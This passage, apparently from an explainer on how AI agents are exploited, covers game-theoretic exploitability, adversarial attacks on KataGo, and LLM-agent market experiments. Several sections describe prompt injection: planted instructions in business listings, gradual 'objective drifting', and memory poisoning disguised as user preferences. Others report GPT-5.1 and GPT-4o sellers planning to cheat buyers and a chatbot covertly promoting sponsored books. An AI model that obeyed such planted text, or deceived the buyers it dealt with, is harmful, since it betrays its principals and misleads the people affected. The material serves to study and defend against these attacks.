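A player who plays safely gives up some of the profit it could have made from weak opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move equally often at random averages 0 against someone who always plays rock, while playing paper would earn 1 a round. A safe player gives up less in poker, because some of a weak opponent's errors lose money even to a player who isn't looking for them, but a player who studies the opponent can still win more. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that learns to do this. The agent made large gains against several kinds of hand-written weak player and stayed competitive against equilibrium strategies.

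An agent usually has to leave the minimax strategy to exploit an opponent's weakness, and the opponent can fake that weakness. It might play rock for fifty low-stakes rounds, wait for the agent to settle on paper, and switch to scissors when the stakes rise. According to *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025), even strong language models stop randomizing against weaker opponents and try to exploit their patterns instead, which is sensible if the patterns are real.

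### Can language models play unpredictably?

The most recent measurements suggest that language models are not good at mixing, even though they produce text by random sampling. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six models play versions of matching pennies in which one outcome has an unusually large prize. In one version, the row player earns $80 if it plays Top and the other player plays Left, and $10 or $20 otherwise. The column player always earns $10 if the choices match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right) and $20 if they don't.

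In equilibrium the row player should play Top half the time, however big the prize, because only an even split gives the column player no reason to prefer one choice over the other. With reasoning switched on, all six models played Top between 95% and 99.7% of the time when the large prize was eight times the base prize. In an earlier laboratory experiment, people played Top 96% of the time. If the row player chooses Top 95% of the time, a column player who always plays Right averages $19.50 a game, up from $15 in equilibrium, while the row player averages $10.50, down from $18.75. The extra $4.50 gives an opponent a reason to learn that the row player favors Top, though it isn't exploitability in the strict sense because the game is not zero-sum.

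With a smaller prize that made the two actions equally attractive, the models nearly always picked whichever action the prompt listed first. Foster had varied that order, so their choices split about evenly and looked like mixing. Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, picked the first action in all 1,440 replies, so an opponent who had seen the prompt could have predicted every one. If many firms use the same model, what an opponent learns by playing one agent may also work on the others.

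A model can choose the wrong probabilities or fail to follow the right ones. Foster tested how well models follow probabilities by telling them which ones to use. None could do so reliably unaided, and showing a model its own past choices did not solve the problem. A tool that returns random numbers helped a lot, but even with it most models remained exploitable in the game because they still chose poor probabilities. None of the six models is its maker's most capable, so stronger ones may do better.

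*Failure to Mix* reported the opposite combination, in which models worked out the correct mix but did not play it. Prompting alone can also provide a remedy. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) has the model write a random string and derive its move from it. The paper tested this in hundred-game matches of rock-paper-scissors against ten strong programs that could see all of both players' past moves, and reports that the model could defend itself.

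Choosing the right probabilities is harder in an unfamiliar game. Nie and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, unnamed games with random payoff tables. They counted a success if the best of four answers had a scaled exploitability under 0.10. The model handled textbook games perfectly, but succeeded on only 34% of the random games with two moves per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. Showing it three solved examples cut its success on two-move games to 10%. Training on correct solutions to the two- and three-move games raised success on five-move games to 61%. Training with low exploitability as the only reward, without showing the model any solutions, gave an average of 37%, though results varied widely between training runs.

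### The program that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs

Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many for anyone to compute a best response. But any opponent that beats a program sets a lower limit on its exploitability, and researchers can train opponents for that purpose. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned the game by playing against itself. At each turn it estimates its chance of winning and searches through possible continuations; the amount of search is measured in "visits". At 4,096 visits a move, it was already much stronger than the best human players.

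The researchers trained an adversary program by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary had no access to KataGo's internal weights, but it could query KataGo's network for the moves it would play in any position, and it used the results to plan ahead. Its first successful strategy was to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. This worked 99.9% of the time when KataGo played without search. The researchers then added a rule to KataGo that forbade premature passing, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

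So they trained another. The new adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game KataGo typically puts its own chance of winning above 99%, and it often notices the danger only one move before the capture. The attack also worked on KataGo without the extra rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
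| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits take over an hour a move on good consumer hardware, so extra search is not much of a defence in practice.

If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players draw lots for colours, the value of the game is 0.5. A program that wins 2.7% of its games against some opponent therefore has an exploitability of at least 0.473, out of a maximum of 0.5.

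The adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. Wang and colleagues trained it only to beat KataGo, using about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, and even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Nothing in these games suggests that KataGo's preferences are inconsistent. Its goal is to win, and it picks moves that it rates as likely to win, but its ratings are badly wrong in positions with rings, which it had seldom met while playing itself.

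In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary had stopped winning against a network trained this way, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. After further training against the new network, the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and tried two more. One alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, so that KataGo trained against each new adversary in turn. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small local patches, with a transformer, the design behind language models. For each defended program they trained a fresh adversary:

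| Defence | KataGo's visits per move | New adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network won only 27% when KataGo searched with 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, an account by the research institute FAR.AI. Another adversary, trained from an early checkpoint against the nine-round defender, won 81% of games at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096. However, each defence covered little beyond the attacks it had been exposed to. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any fixed attack, but the defended program lost again to a slightly different ring, which a human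 would handle in the same way. They also found an attack with no ring, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. Since the transformer was vulnerable too, they suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that share its blind spots.

KataGo has since changed. According to its training log, the project made its first official release with transformer support in July 2026 and moved its main training run to transformers that August. The project describes the new networks as stronger and more efficient, but the log includes no tests against ring attacks, and the earlier transformer's 78% loss rate is a reason not to assume that the new design fixes the problem. In August 2026 Ke Jie, a former world champion who once lost to the Go program AlphaGo, said in a livestream that anyone who plays dumb can now beat the best programs. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*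 (2026), Ke added that this works even when the program starts nine stones ahead. This is a remark rather than a test, but it agrees with the earlier experiments.

For comparison, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo in July 2026, apparently by ordinary play, but needed a two-stone head start. He won the series two games to one (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). His first win was also the first by any professional over KataGo in an official game, according to 천 (2026), *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*.

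### Bargaining, where the worst opponent also hurts itself

Exploitability works well as a measure in Go and rock-paper-scissors because the opponent who does best for itself also does the most damage. This isn't true when both sides can gain from a deal. Suppose the architecture office values a monitor at $210, the seller would sell it for anything over $200, and prices are in whole dollars. The most damaging seller refuses to sell. The office gains nothing against that seller however well it bargains, so its worst-case result doesn't show whether its bargaining strategy is good or bad.

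NashConv doesn't help either. Suppose the office accepts any price below $210, and the seller asks $209. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so NashConv is zero. If the office instead accepts nothing above $201 and the seller asks $201, NashConv is zero for the same reason, even though the office is $8 better off.

A seller can try to secure the first outcome by threatening to sell at $209 or not at all. The office may doubt the threat, since a seller whose offer is refused would rather take $205 than nothing. The threat becomes credible if the seller can't back down, for instance because the price is set in software that nobody on duty can change. An agent that only maximizes its own payoff will then pay, because gaining $1 is better than gaining nothing. Under NashConv, refusing would even count as a $1 mistake. But if sellers know in advance that an agent refuses anything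 over $205, those who can still choose their price have a reason to ask $205. This policy is risky, because if the seller has also committed to $209, there is no sale and both sides lose the $10 they could have shared.

In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent* (2012), William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player can build a similar threat into a simple rule for a repeated game. In each round of the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player's surplus is whatever it earns above 1, the payoff for mutual defection. The extortioner in the following example looks only at the previous round and cooperates with a probability that guarantees it three times the other player's surplus.

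| Last round | Payoffs (extortioner, other) | Extortioner's surplus minus 3 × other's | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | 2 − 6 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0, 5 | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only the other cooperated | 5, 0 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each entry in the last column is 1 if the extortioner has just cooperated, or 0 if it has just defected, plus one twenty-sixth of the entry in the third column. The extortioner's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling over a long game, so these adjustments must average zero. The third column must therefore average zero too, which means the extortioner's average surplus is three times the other player's, whatever the other player does.

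The other player's best response is to cooperate every time. The extortioner then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and averages about 3.73 to the other player's 1.91. If the other player always defected, both would average 1. So a player that takes the extortioner's rule as fixed and only maximizes its own payoff gives in, accepting less than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. Press and Dyson point out that a player who understands the extortioner's strategy can refuse. Refusing lowers that player's payoff by 0.91 a round and the extortioner's by 2.73, so it may be worthwhile if the extortioner can change its rule. Two extortioners who meet each other get no surplus.

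### A market in which buyers cannot check what they get

Sellers of many real services have another kind of advantage. A garage knows whether your car needs a new gearbox, and you may never find out. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, built a market like this from copies of GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in late 2025. Four sellers competed for four buyers. Each buyer had a problem that was equally likely to be big or small, and only the seller could tell which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and solved only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and solved both kinds. A solved problem was worth 10 to the buyer, and a buyer who stayed out of the market got 1.6. Sellers posted a price for each treatment, and buyers had to commit before the diagnosis.

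In one version of the market, sellers had to charge for the treatment they actually gave, so a careful buyer could predict which treatment a seller would give by comparing profit margins. Sellers with no particular instructions asked on average 4 for the cheap treatment, a margin of 2, and 7 for the expensive one, a margin of 1. Since the cheap treatment was more profitable, a buyer should have expected to get it every time. It worked half the time, so the deal was worth 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1. Every buyer bought, even though staying out was worth 1.6.

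Sellers instructed to maximize their own payoff asked 5 and 9 on average, a margin of 3 on both, so they had nothing to gain by choosing the wrong treatment. With honest treatment, the deal was worth 10 − 7 = 3 to a buyer, but no buyer accepted it. The buyers seem to have looked at how high the prices were rather than at the incentives they gave the seller.

In the version with no rules, a seller could also give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Standard theory predicts that competition will push the higher price down to 3, which is low enough that buyers gain from entering even though they expect the cheap treatment. In one-off markets, GPT-5.1 sellers asked for much more than 3, and buyers stayed away unless the sellers had been prompted to maximize the two sides' total payoff. Prices fell over sixteen rounds, and when sellers aimed to maximize their own payoff, almost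 all buyers bought from the fourth round on. These sellers planned to give the cheap treatment to nearly every buyer with a big problem.

In markets with self-interested sellers, buyers earned less when they could recognize individual sellers from round to round, even though they could have avoided the ones that had cheated them. The four buyers together earned 55 over the sixteen rounds, compared with 160 when sellers were anonymous. They would have earned about 102 if they had all stayed out. With uninstructed sellers, buyers earned more when sellers were recognizable (184) than when they were anonymous (103).

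Erlei and Meub compare these results with an earlier laboratory experiment on people. In the market with no rules and anonymous sellers, human sellers gave the cheap treatment for 73% of big problems, and uninstructed GPT-5.1 sellers intended to do so for 99.8%. AI buyers still earned more than human buyers, 1.61 a round compared with 1.21, because they paid less. When sellers had to charge for the treatment they gave, human buyers earned 2.18 a round. AI buyers earned 1.33, less than they would have earned by staying out of the market.

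That version is the clearest case of strategic exploitation, because the sellers could not bill for work they had not done. The buyers knew the rules and could see the prices, but they tended to buy whenever prices were low, so sellers could profit by posting low prices and skimping on the treatment. A seller who bills for an expensive treatment after giving a cheap one comes closer to manipulation.

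Telling the sellers to care about fairness, or about the total payoff, nearly eliminated undertreatment. But a buyer can't write the seller's prompt, so changing the rules protects buyers more dependably. When sellers were liable for solving the problem, every buyer entered the market, even in one-off trades. Entering was the right choice, although sellers without those instructions still overcharged when they could.

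Some auctions protect bidders in a similar way. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so your best bid is what the item is worth to you, whatever the others bid. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) found in *Engineering Simplicity* that older language models got this wrong. With values between $0 and $49, GPT-4o bid $3.30 too little on average and Gemma 3 27B bid $5.30 too little, so they would lose some items they could have bought for less than they were worth. When the price rose during the auction and the models only had to decide whether to stay in, the average shortfalls shrank to $0.50 and $0.30. More capable models bid close to their true values even without this change.

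## How do false claims, persuasion and planted instructions cost an agent?

A second-price auction does not protect a bidder who is mistaken about what is on sale, and a seller can often profit by causing that mistake. Manipulation is easier to understand once we know when new information can only help an agent.

### What free information is worth

Suppose the architecture office's agent is considering a used monitor that costs $50. The monitor is worth $100 to the office if it works and nothing if it doesn't, and the agent estimates a 0.6 chance that it works. Buying it gains the office 0.6 × 100 − 50 = $10 on average. If the agent can first run a free test that is always right, it will buy only a working monitor, and the average gain rises to 0.6 × (100 − 50) = $30.

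In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved a general version of this. An agent that maximizes expected utility never lowers its expected utility by taking in free information before it decides. Write P(Hᵢ, Eₖ) for the probability that hypothesis Hᵢ is true and the test gives result Eₖ, and u(a, Hᵢ) for the utility of option a if Hᵢ is true. Good's theorem is the inequality

Σₖ maxₐ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ, Eₖ) u(a, Hᵢ) ≥ maxₐ Σₖ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ, Eₖ) u(a, Hᵢ)

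The left side describes an agent that picks the best option after seeing the result, and the right side describes one that has to pick a single option for every result. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that has seen the result can still choose whatever it would have chosen without it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Savage's 1954 book.

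The theorem concerns averages, so a tip that is worth hearing can still mislead in a particular case. More importantly for an agent that deals with strangers, the averages use the agent's own probabilities, including its beliefs about how the test works. Suppose the seller supplies the test, which passes every monitor, and the agent believes it is perfect. Before the test, the agent expects to gain 0.6 × (100 − 80) = $12. After a pass, it values the monitor at $100 and pays $80 for something worth $60 on average, so it loses $20 on average. Its only mistake was to believe that a broken monitor would fail the test, since its arithmetic was right and its preferences were consistent.

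Some philosophers doubt that true information is always safe. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow imagine a clock with one hand, sixty possible positions and no markings. At a glance, you can tell where the hand is to within one position. A bookmaker sells two tickets at 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the position is odd and the other if it is even. Before looking, you value each at 50 cents and buy neither. If the hand is at 53, a glance narrows the position to 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so you now value the even ticket at 67 cents, buy it and lose. Wherever the hand points, you buy the losing ticket.

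The example works only if you can't tell exactly what evidence the glance gave you. If you knew that your evidence was "52, 53 or 54", you could infer that the hand was at 53. Philosophers disagree about whether perception ever leaves you unsure of your evidence in this way, and Ahmed and Salow claim only that the answer isn't obvious. Another exception matters for agents with gaps in their preferences. In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele show that Good's theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs or desires, given the plausible rules for how such agents decide.

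### True evidence that someone else has chosen

A manipulator can influence a decision without lying. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) describe a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the outcome truthfully, and the judge knows how the investigation works.

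Out of 100 defendants, the prosecutor's best investigation incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent, and clears the other 40. An incriminated defendant is therefore equally likely to be guilty or innocent, which leaves the judge indifferent between the two verdicts. In the model, an indifferent judge convicts, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty.

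The judge reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, convicting the 30 guilty defendants and acquitting 40 innocent ones. Acquitting everybody without any evidence would also have been right 70 times, so the judge gains nothing from the evidence, as the prosecutor designed. This is consistent with Good's theorem, because the evidence has not made the judge worse off. A full investigation would have produced 100 correct verdicts.

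Bayes' rule puts one limit on the prosecutor, which is that the judge's beliefs after the investigation must average out to the belief beforehand (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%). The prosecutor still gains, because raising the judge's estimate to 50% wins a conviction, while lowering it to zero doesn't lose one, since the judge would have acquitted anyway.

The seller of the used monitor can do the same at a price of $80, which the agent would refuse without a test:

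| Test | Chance that the agent buys | Agent's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $0 |
| Perfect | 60% | $12 |
| Also passes 37.5% of broken monitors, and the agent knows it | 75% | $0 |
| Passes everything, but the agent thinks it is perfect | 100% | −$20 |

In the third row, 60 working monitors and 15 broken ones pass out of every 100, so a monitor that passes has an 80% chance of working, which is just enough to justify the price. In the fourth row, an agent that trusts the test completely unless it is a sham will refuse to pay $80 if it thinks the chance of a sham is above 37.5%, because a monitor that passes then has less than an 80% chance of working. The axioms don't determine how suspicious the agent should be.

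Geanakoplos (2021), in *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, studied agents that, unlike the judge, don't understand where the evidence comes from. They take true statements at face value and don't notice what is missing. One of the paper's examples can be retold with an agent buying monitors for an office. Out of every seven monitors, three are sound, two have a bad panel and two have a bad power supply. A sound monitor gains the office $7 and a faulty one loses it $7, so buying without knowing which is which loses $1 on average, and the agent would refuse.

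Now a seller who never lies mentions only the parts that work. When the agent hears that the power supply is fine, it rules out bad power supplies. That leaves three sound monitors for every two with a bad panel, so it buys. It also buys when it hears that the panel is fine, or that both parts are. It therefore buys every monitor and loses $1 on average. A more careful agent would infer that the panel is probably bad when the seller doesn't mention it.

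Geanakoplos worked out how careless an agent can be before true information hurts it. Roughly, the agent is safe if it never rules out the truth, would recognize what it knows in any situation it considers possible, and takes in facts in a fixed order. Suppose the agent always inspects the panel itself and relies on the seller only for the power supply. It still fails to notice the seller's silence, so it buys the two monitors with bad power supplies. But it refuses the two with bad panels, and gains $1 on average. An agent that can't judge a seller's motives can get some protection with little effort by following its own checklist.

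### Beliefs, choices and tasks

The sham test and the selective seller both manipulate the agent by changing its beliefs. Correcting those beliefs would let the agent choose well again. Manipulation can also work in two other ways.

Persuasion can change an agent's choice without giving it any new facts. A seller might reword a figure the agent already has, or repeat a request until the agent gives in. In Project Vend, an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run a shop, customers talked the model into giving discounts.

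Prompt injection replaces an AI agent's task. An attacker places text in material the agent reads, such as a product page or an email, and words it so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Language models are vulnerable to this because they receive both the principal's request and the seller's web page as text, and have to work out which text to obey. An agent that has fallen for an injection may know all the relevant facts and reason well about them while carrying out a task its principal didn't set.

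One message can use more than one channel. A product page that tells agents to avoid all rival shops because the police have closed them contains both an instruction and a lie.

Coherence doesn't protect an agent against false claims, persuasion or planted instructions. An agent with coherent probabilities can still be 99% sure of a lie. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms describe an agent's preferences at one time, so an agent that prefers monitor A before reading a sales pitch and monitor B afterwards can satisfy all four both times. An agent that treated equivalent descriptions as the same option, and never changed its ranking without new evidence, would resist rewording, but the axioms don't require either habit. An agent that has taken on an attacker's task can maximize expected utility for the attacker.

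### Promises too large to ignore

Strict maximization can even make an agent easier to exploit. Suppose a stranger asks the agent for $5 and promises an enormous reward later. The agent gives the promise a one-in-a-billion chance of being true. If the promised reward is worth $1,000, the expected return is a tiny fraction of a cent and the agent refuses. If it is worth $10 billion, the expected return is $10 and the agent pays. Promising a larger reward takes the stranger no extra effort. Eliezer Yudkowsky called this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward justifies belief in God.

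The agent may reasonably find bigger promises harder to believe, but to be safe, its confidence has to fall at least as fast as the promises grow. For example, it must consider a reward a thousand times larger at least a thousand times less likely. Coherence doesn't guarantee this. If the agent's confidence falls more slowly, some promise will be big enough to make it pay, and a stranger who knows its probabilities can work out how big a promise to make.

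Limiting the agent's utility would solve the problem, and the agent would still maximize expected utility. If nothing could be worth more than $1 million to it, it would never pay $5 for a promise it thought had less than a 1 in 200,000 chance of being kept. Any agent with a finite list of possible outcomes already has such a limit, but the limit may be too high to help.

Alternatively, the agent could ignore any outcome with a probability below, say, one in a million. Most people do roughly this with such strangers, and it works, but it violates continuity. If the agent ignores small chances of $10 billion, no gamble between that sum and nothing is exactly as good to it as $5. Someone could also get around the rule by dividing a serious risk into pieces that are each too small for the agent to consider. Still, the rule keeps the agent from paying the stranger, whereas a strict maximizer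 with no limit on its utility may pay.

### Lies and speed in a simulated market

Experiments with language models have tested more ordinary tricks. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which customers' AI agents bought from the AI agents of restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted up to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. A purchase was worth twice the items' average price if it met every requirement and nothing if it didn't. The price paid was subtracted in both cases.

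The researchers then added manipulative text to business descriptions, using fake awards, invented popularity, scare stories about competitors, and a weaker and a stronger planted instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost completely unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of the manipulation, though the stronger planted instruction had some effect on Gemini. Planted instructions often caused GPT-4o and two small open-weight models to send every payment to the manipulative business. Fake awards and invented popularity also worked on the two small models.

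Every model, including those that resisted lies, strongly favoured the first offer it received. Agents accepted first offers 60% to 100% of the time and seldom accepted third ones. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of being first at 10 to 30 times, although in the mildest case, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, it was 4.5 times (60% against 13.3%). Claude Sonnet 4.5, which best withstood manipulation, took the first offer every time in some conditions. By contrast, most of the stronger models showed little preference for businesses at the top of the search results.

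An agent that takes the first offer loses nothing if the later ones are no better. But a seller who knows the agent does this can reply faster and charge more, without saying anything false. This is strategic exploitation, and a filter for lies or planted instructions would not catch it.

The agents also did worse when they had more options. When the search tool returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. An ideal agent could have ignored the extra results, by the same reasoning as in Good's theorem. Most of these agents contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. The researchers suspect that longer lists led some agents to contact worse businesses and accept their early offers. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may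 search more thoroughly.

### The price of a sentence

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured in money how much a seller can gain from a well-chosen sentence. They showed language models two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added one sentence to the description of one of them. Then they raised that product's price until the model recommended it only half the time. The final difference in price is what the sentence is worth to the seller. In the main study, seven models made 113,472 choices between headphones or between coffee machines.

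When prices are equal, many added sentences seem equally persuasive. With GPT-4o, six of them each won at least 95% of the choices, but they were worth anywhere from 1.6% to 21.4% of the product's price. Calling the headphones "a popular choice" was worth 0.7%, less than the 2% for a neutral factual sentence. Calling them a best-seller with over 10,000 customers was worth 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 pair.

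The models differed in which sentences influenced their choices. The table shows the percentage increase in the price of headphones that each sentence offset. Jev is a model that outputs a probability for each option instead of text.

| Model | Best-seller, 10,000 customers | Best-seller, 100,000 customers | Expert recommendation | "Only a few left" | Kept by 9 in 10, not returned by 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
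| GPT-4o | 12.9 | 21.4 | 19.8 | 1.6 | 22.3 |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.8 | 8.0 | 1.6 | 0 | 7.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.4 | 15.1 | 14.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jev | 2.0 | 15.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0 |

The last column is the clearest example of persuasion without new facts. One description said that nine in ten buyers keep the product, and the other expressed the same fact as one in ten returning it. GPT-4o would recommend the first even when it cost up to 22.3% more than the second. Using a percentage instead of the equivalent fraction made no difference, so the model doesn't respond to every rewording.

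The other columns are harder to interpret. The experiment treated every claim as true, and a true report that 100,000 people bought something is some evidence of quality, so paying a little extra may be reasonable. GPT-4o also gave more weight to relevant claims. A recommendation from audio experts was worth only 1.9% on a coffee machine, while one from suitable experts was worth 21.6%. A low figure can mean either that a sentence has little influence or that the model is very sensitive to price. Claude Sonnet usually picked the expert-recommended headphones when the prices were equal, but stopped picking them after a small price increase.

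An agent can have these weaknesses and still be coherent. If it consistently values a best-seller claim at 12.9% of the price, its trade-off is stable, but its principal pays more for the same headphones.

Buecheler and colleagues used simple choices between two products, with no reviews or searching, and ran the full set of sentences only on GPT-4o and Jev. Their figures are a better guide to which sentences matter than to how much a real shopping agent would overpay.

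AI systems can also persuade people to buy things, which matters if the safeguard is the principal's approval of each purchase. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book to keep, having secretly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time when they used an ordinary search page that ranked those books higher, and 61.2% of the time when they used a chatbot told to promote them.

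Only 22.3% of the people who used the promoting chatbot reported any bias. A warning and a visible "Sponsored" label lowered the share choosing sponsored books to 55.5%, but the drop was not statistically significant. When the chatbot was told to hide its promotion, the share fell to 40.7%, but even fewer people detected the bias. So a principal who hears about the options only from a manipulated agent may well approve the wrong one.

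### Instructions planted a little at a time

Early tests of prompt injection usually put one blunt command in a document and checked whether the agent obeyed. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that unfold over many steps. The benchmark has 644 test cases in 28 simulated settings, including a web shop. One AI model plans each attack, another writes the text and adjusts it to what the target agent does, and a third judges whether the attack worked.

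The attack most relevant to shopping is "objective drifting". In the paper's example, an agent is told to favour low prices, but as it browses, it reads product descriptions and search results that gradually promote another aim, such as loyalty to a brand. Each passage looks harmless on its own. The table shows how often these attacks succeeded, in shops and any other settings tested, and how well two defences worked. One repeated the user's request at every step, and the other used a separate program to detect planted instructions.

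| Model | No defence | Request repeated | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 92.2% | 69.0% | 25.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.2% | 51.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.7% | 31.0% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3.1 | 67.4% | 37.9% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.8% | 10.3% | 15.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.3% | 0.0% | 5.3% |

Repeating the request helped every model, which fits the idea that these agents lose track of their task. But GPT-4o still failed about half the time. The detector helped the four weakest models more than repeating the request did, but it did not help the other two.

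An agent that resists a single blunt command can still fail against subtler attacks. GPT-5.1 obeyed such a command in 2.1% of cases, but in 21.5% when the attacker split a harmful task into steps and gave each one a plausible link to the user's request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted both attacks every time. However, it failed in 38.8% of cases when the attacker's text first entered the agent's long-term memory disguised as the user's own preferences, and Gemini 3 Flash failed in 67.3%. An agent that remembers past sessions can therefore carry a planted preference into a later task, when the page it came from is no longer in view.

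### When sellers can lie and leave

A buyer who can't check a seller's claim may still be able to check the seller's record. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works when GPT-4o plays both buyers and sellers. Each seller offered goods of high or low quality, and buyers discovered the true quality only after paying. The platform fixed the prices, so sellers could cheat only by lying about quality. A seller earned $4 on an honest high-quality sale, $1 on an honest low-quality sale, and $6 by selling a low-quality good as high-quality, in which case the buyer lost $4.

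Buyers could then give the seller a thumbs up or down, and the ratings became public after a delay. Every seller told the researchers they planned to cheat near the end of the market, when a bad rating would no longer hurt. About 63% planned to escape a bad record by returning under a new identity, and 43% planned to take advantage of the early rounds, before any ratings appeared.

These are answers to questions. In the actual sales, sellers passed off low-quality goods as high-quality in about 46 of 357 purchases (13%). All the sellers planned to cheat at the end, but the supply of low-quality goods was largest in the first round and then stayed roughly level.

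In a second version of the market, sellers could also back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1 and would receive the deposit if the claim was false. A successful challenge turned the seller's $6 profit into a $2 loss, and the buyer's $4 loss into a $3 gain. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability c, a false claim backed by a deposit earns the seller 6 − 8c dollars on average, which is less than the $4 from an honest high-quality sale when c is above 1/4.

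Unlike the sham monitor test, the deposits created a reason for the seller's report to depend on the facts. False sales fell to 14 out of about 462, or 3%. Buyers' total gains nearly doubled, from 776 to 1,485, and sellers' profits rose from 1,234 to 1,625 because more trades took place. These are averages over only five runs, and the number of false sales varied a lot between runs.

The protection was weaker when sellers received messages about a price war. They made an average of 8 false sales with deposits and 9.8 without, a difference too small to mean much over five runs. When the messages were about rising platform fees instead, sellers in the market with deposits made no false sales.

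## How can one tell which kind of loss has occurred?

A missing $9 looks the same on a bank statement whether the agent spent it on circular swaps, paid it to a seller who knew its habits, or lost it because of a lie. The owner needs to know which of these happened because the remedies differ.

Each weakness can occur without the other two. The coherent agent that always plays rock because it expects mostly scissors is open only to strategic exploitation if nothing it sees or hears changes its mind. A second agent chooses rock, paper and scissors at random with equal probability, inspects goods itself and ignores what sellers tell it, but it can be money-pumped because it ranks three monitors in a circle. A third agent has a consistent ranking and shops where everyone pays the same fixed prices, but it is manipulated when it believes a forged review.

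| Agent | Against an opponent who predicts it | Against a money pump or Dutch book | Against a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent, always plays rock | Loses 1 a round | Safe | Safe, because no message changes its move |
| Mixes its moves equally, ranks monitors in a circle | Safe on average | Pays a fee for every swap | Safe, because it ignores claims |
| Coherent, pays fixed prices, believes reviews | Safe | Safe | Overpays for the reviewed monitor |

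Some of the buyer's safety comes from the setting. Because the shop's prices are fixed, it can't gain by predicting what the buyer will do. The buyer might do badly if it had to haggle.

### Replaying the loss

To find the cause of a loss, replay the episode with one thing changed and see whether the loss disappears:

1. Correct the information. Remove false claims and planted instructions, restore what the other party left out, and state the facts in neutral words. If the loss disappears, the cause was manipulation.
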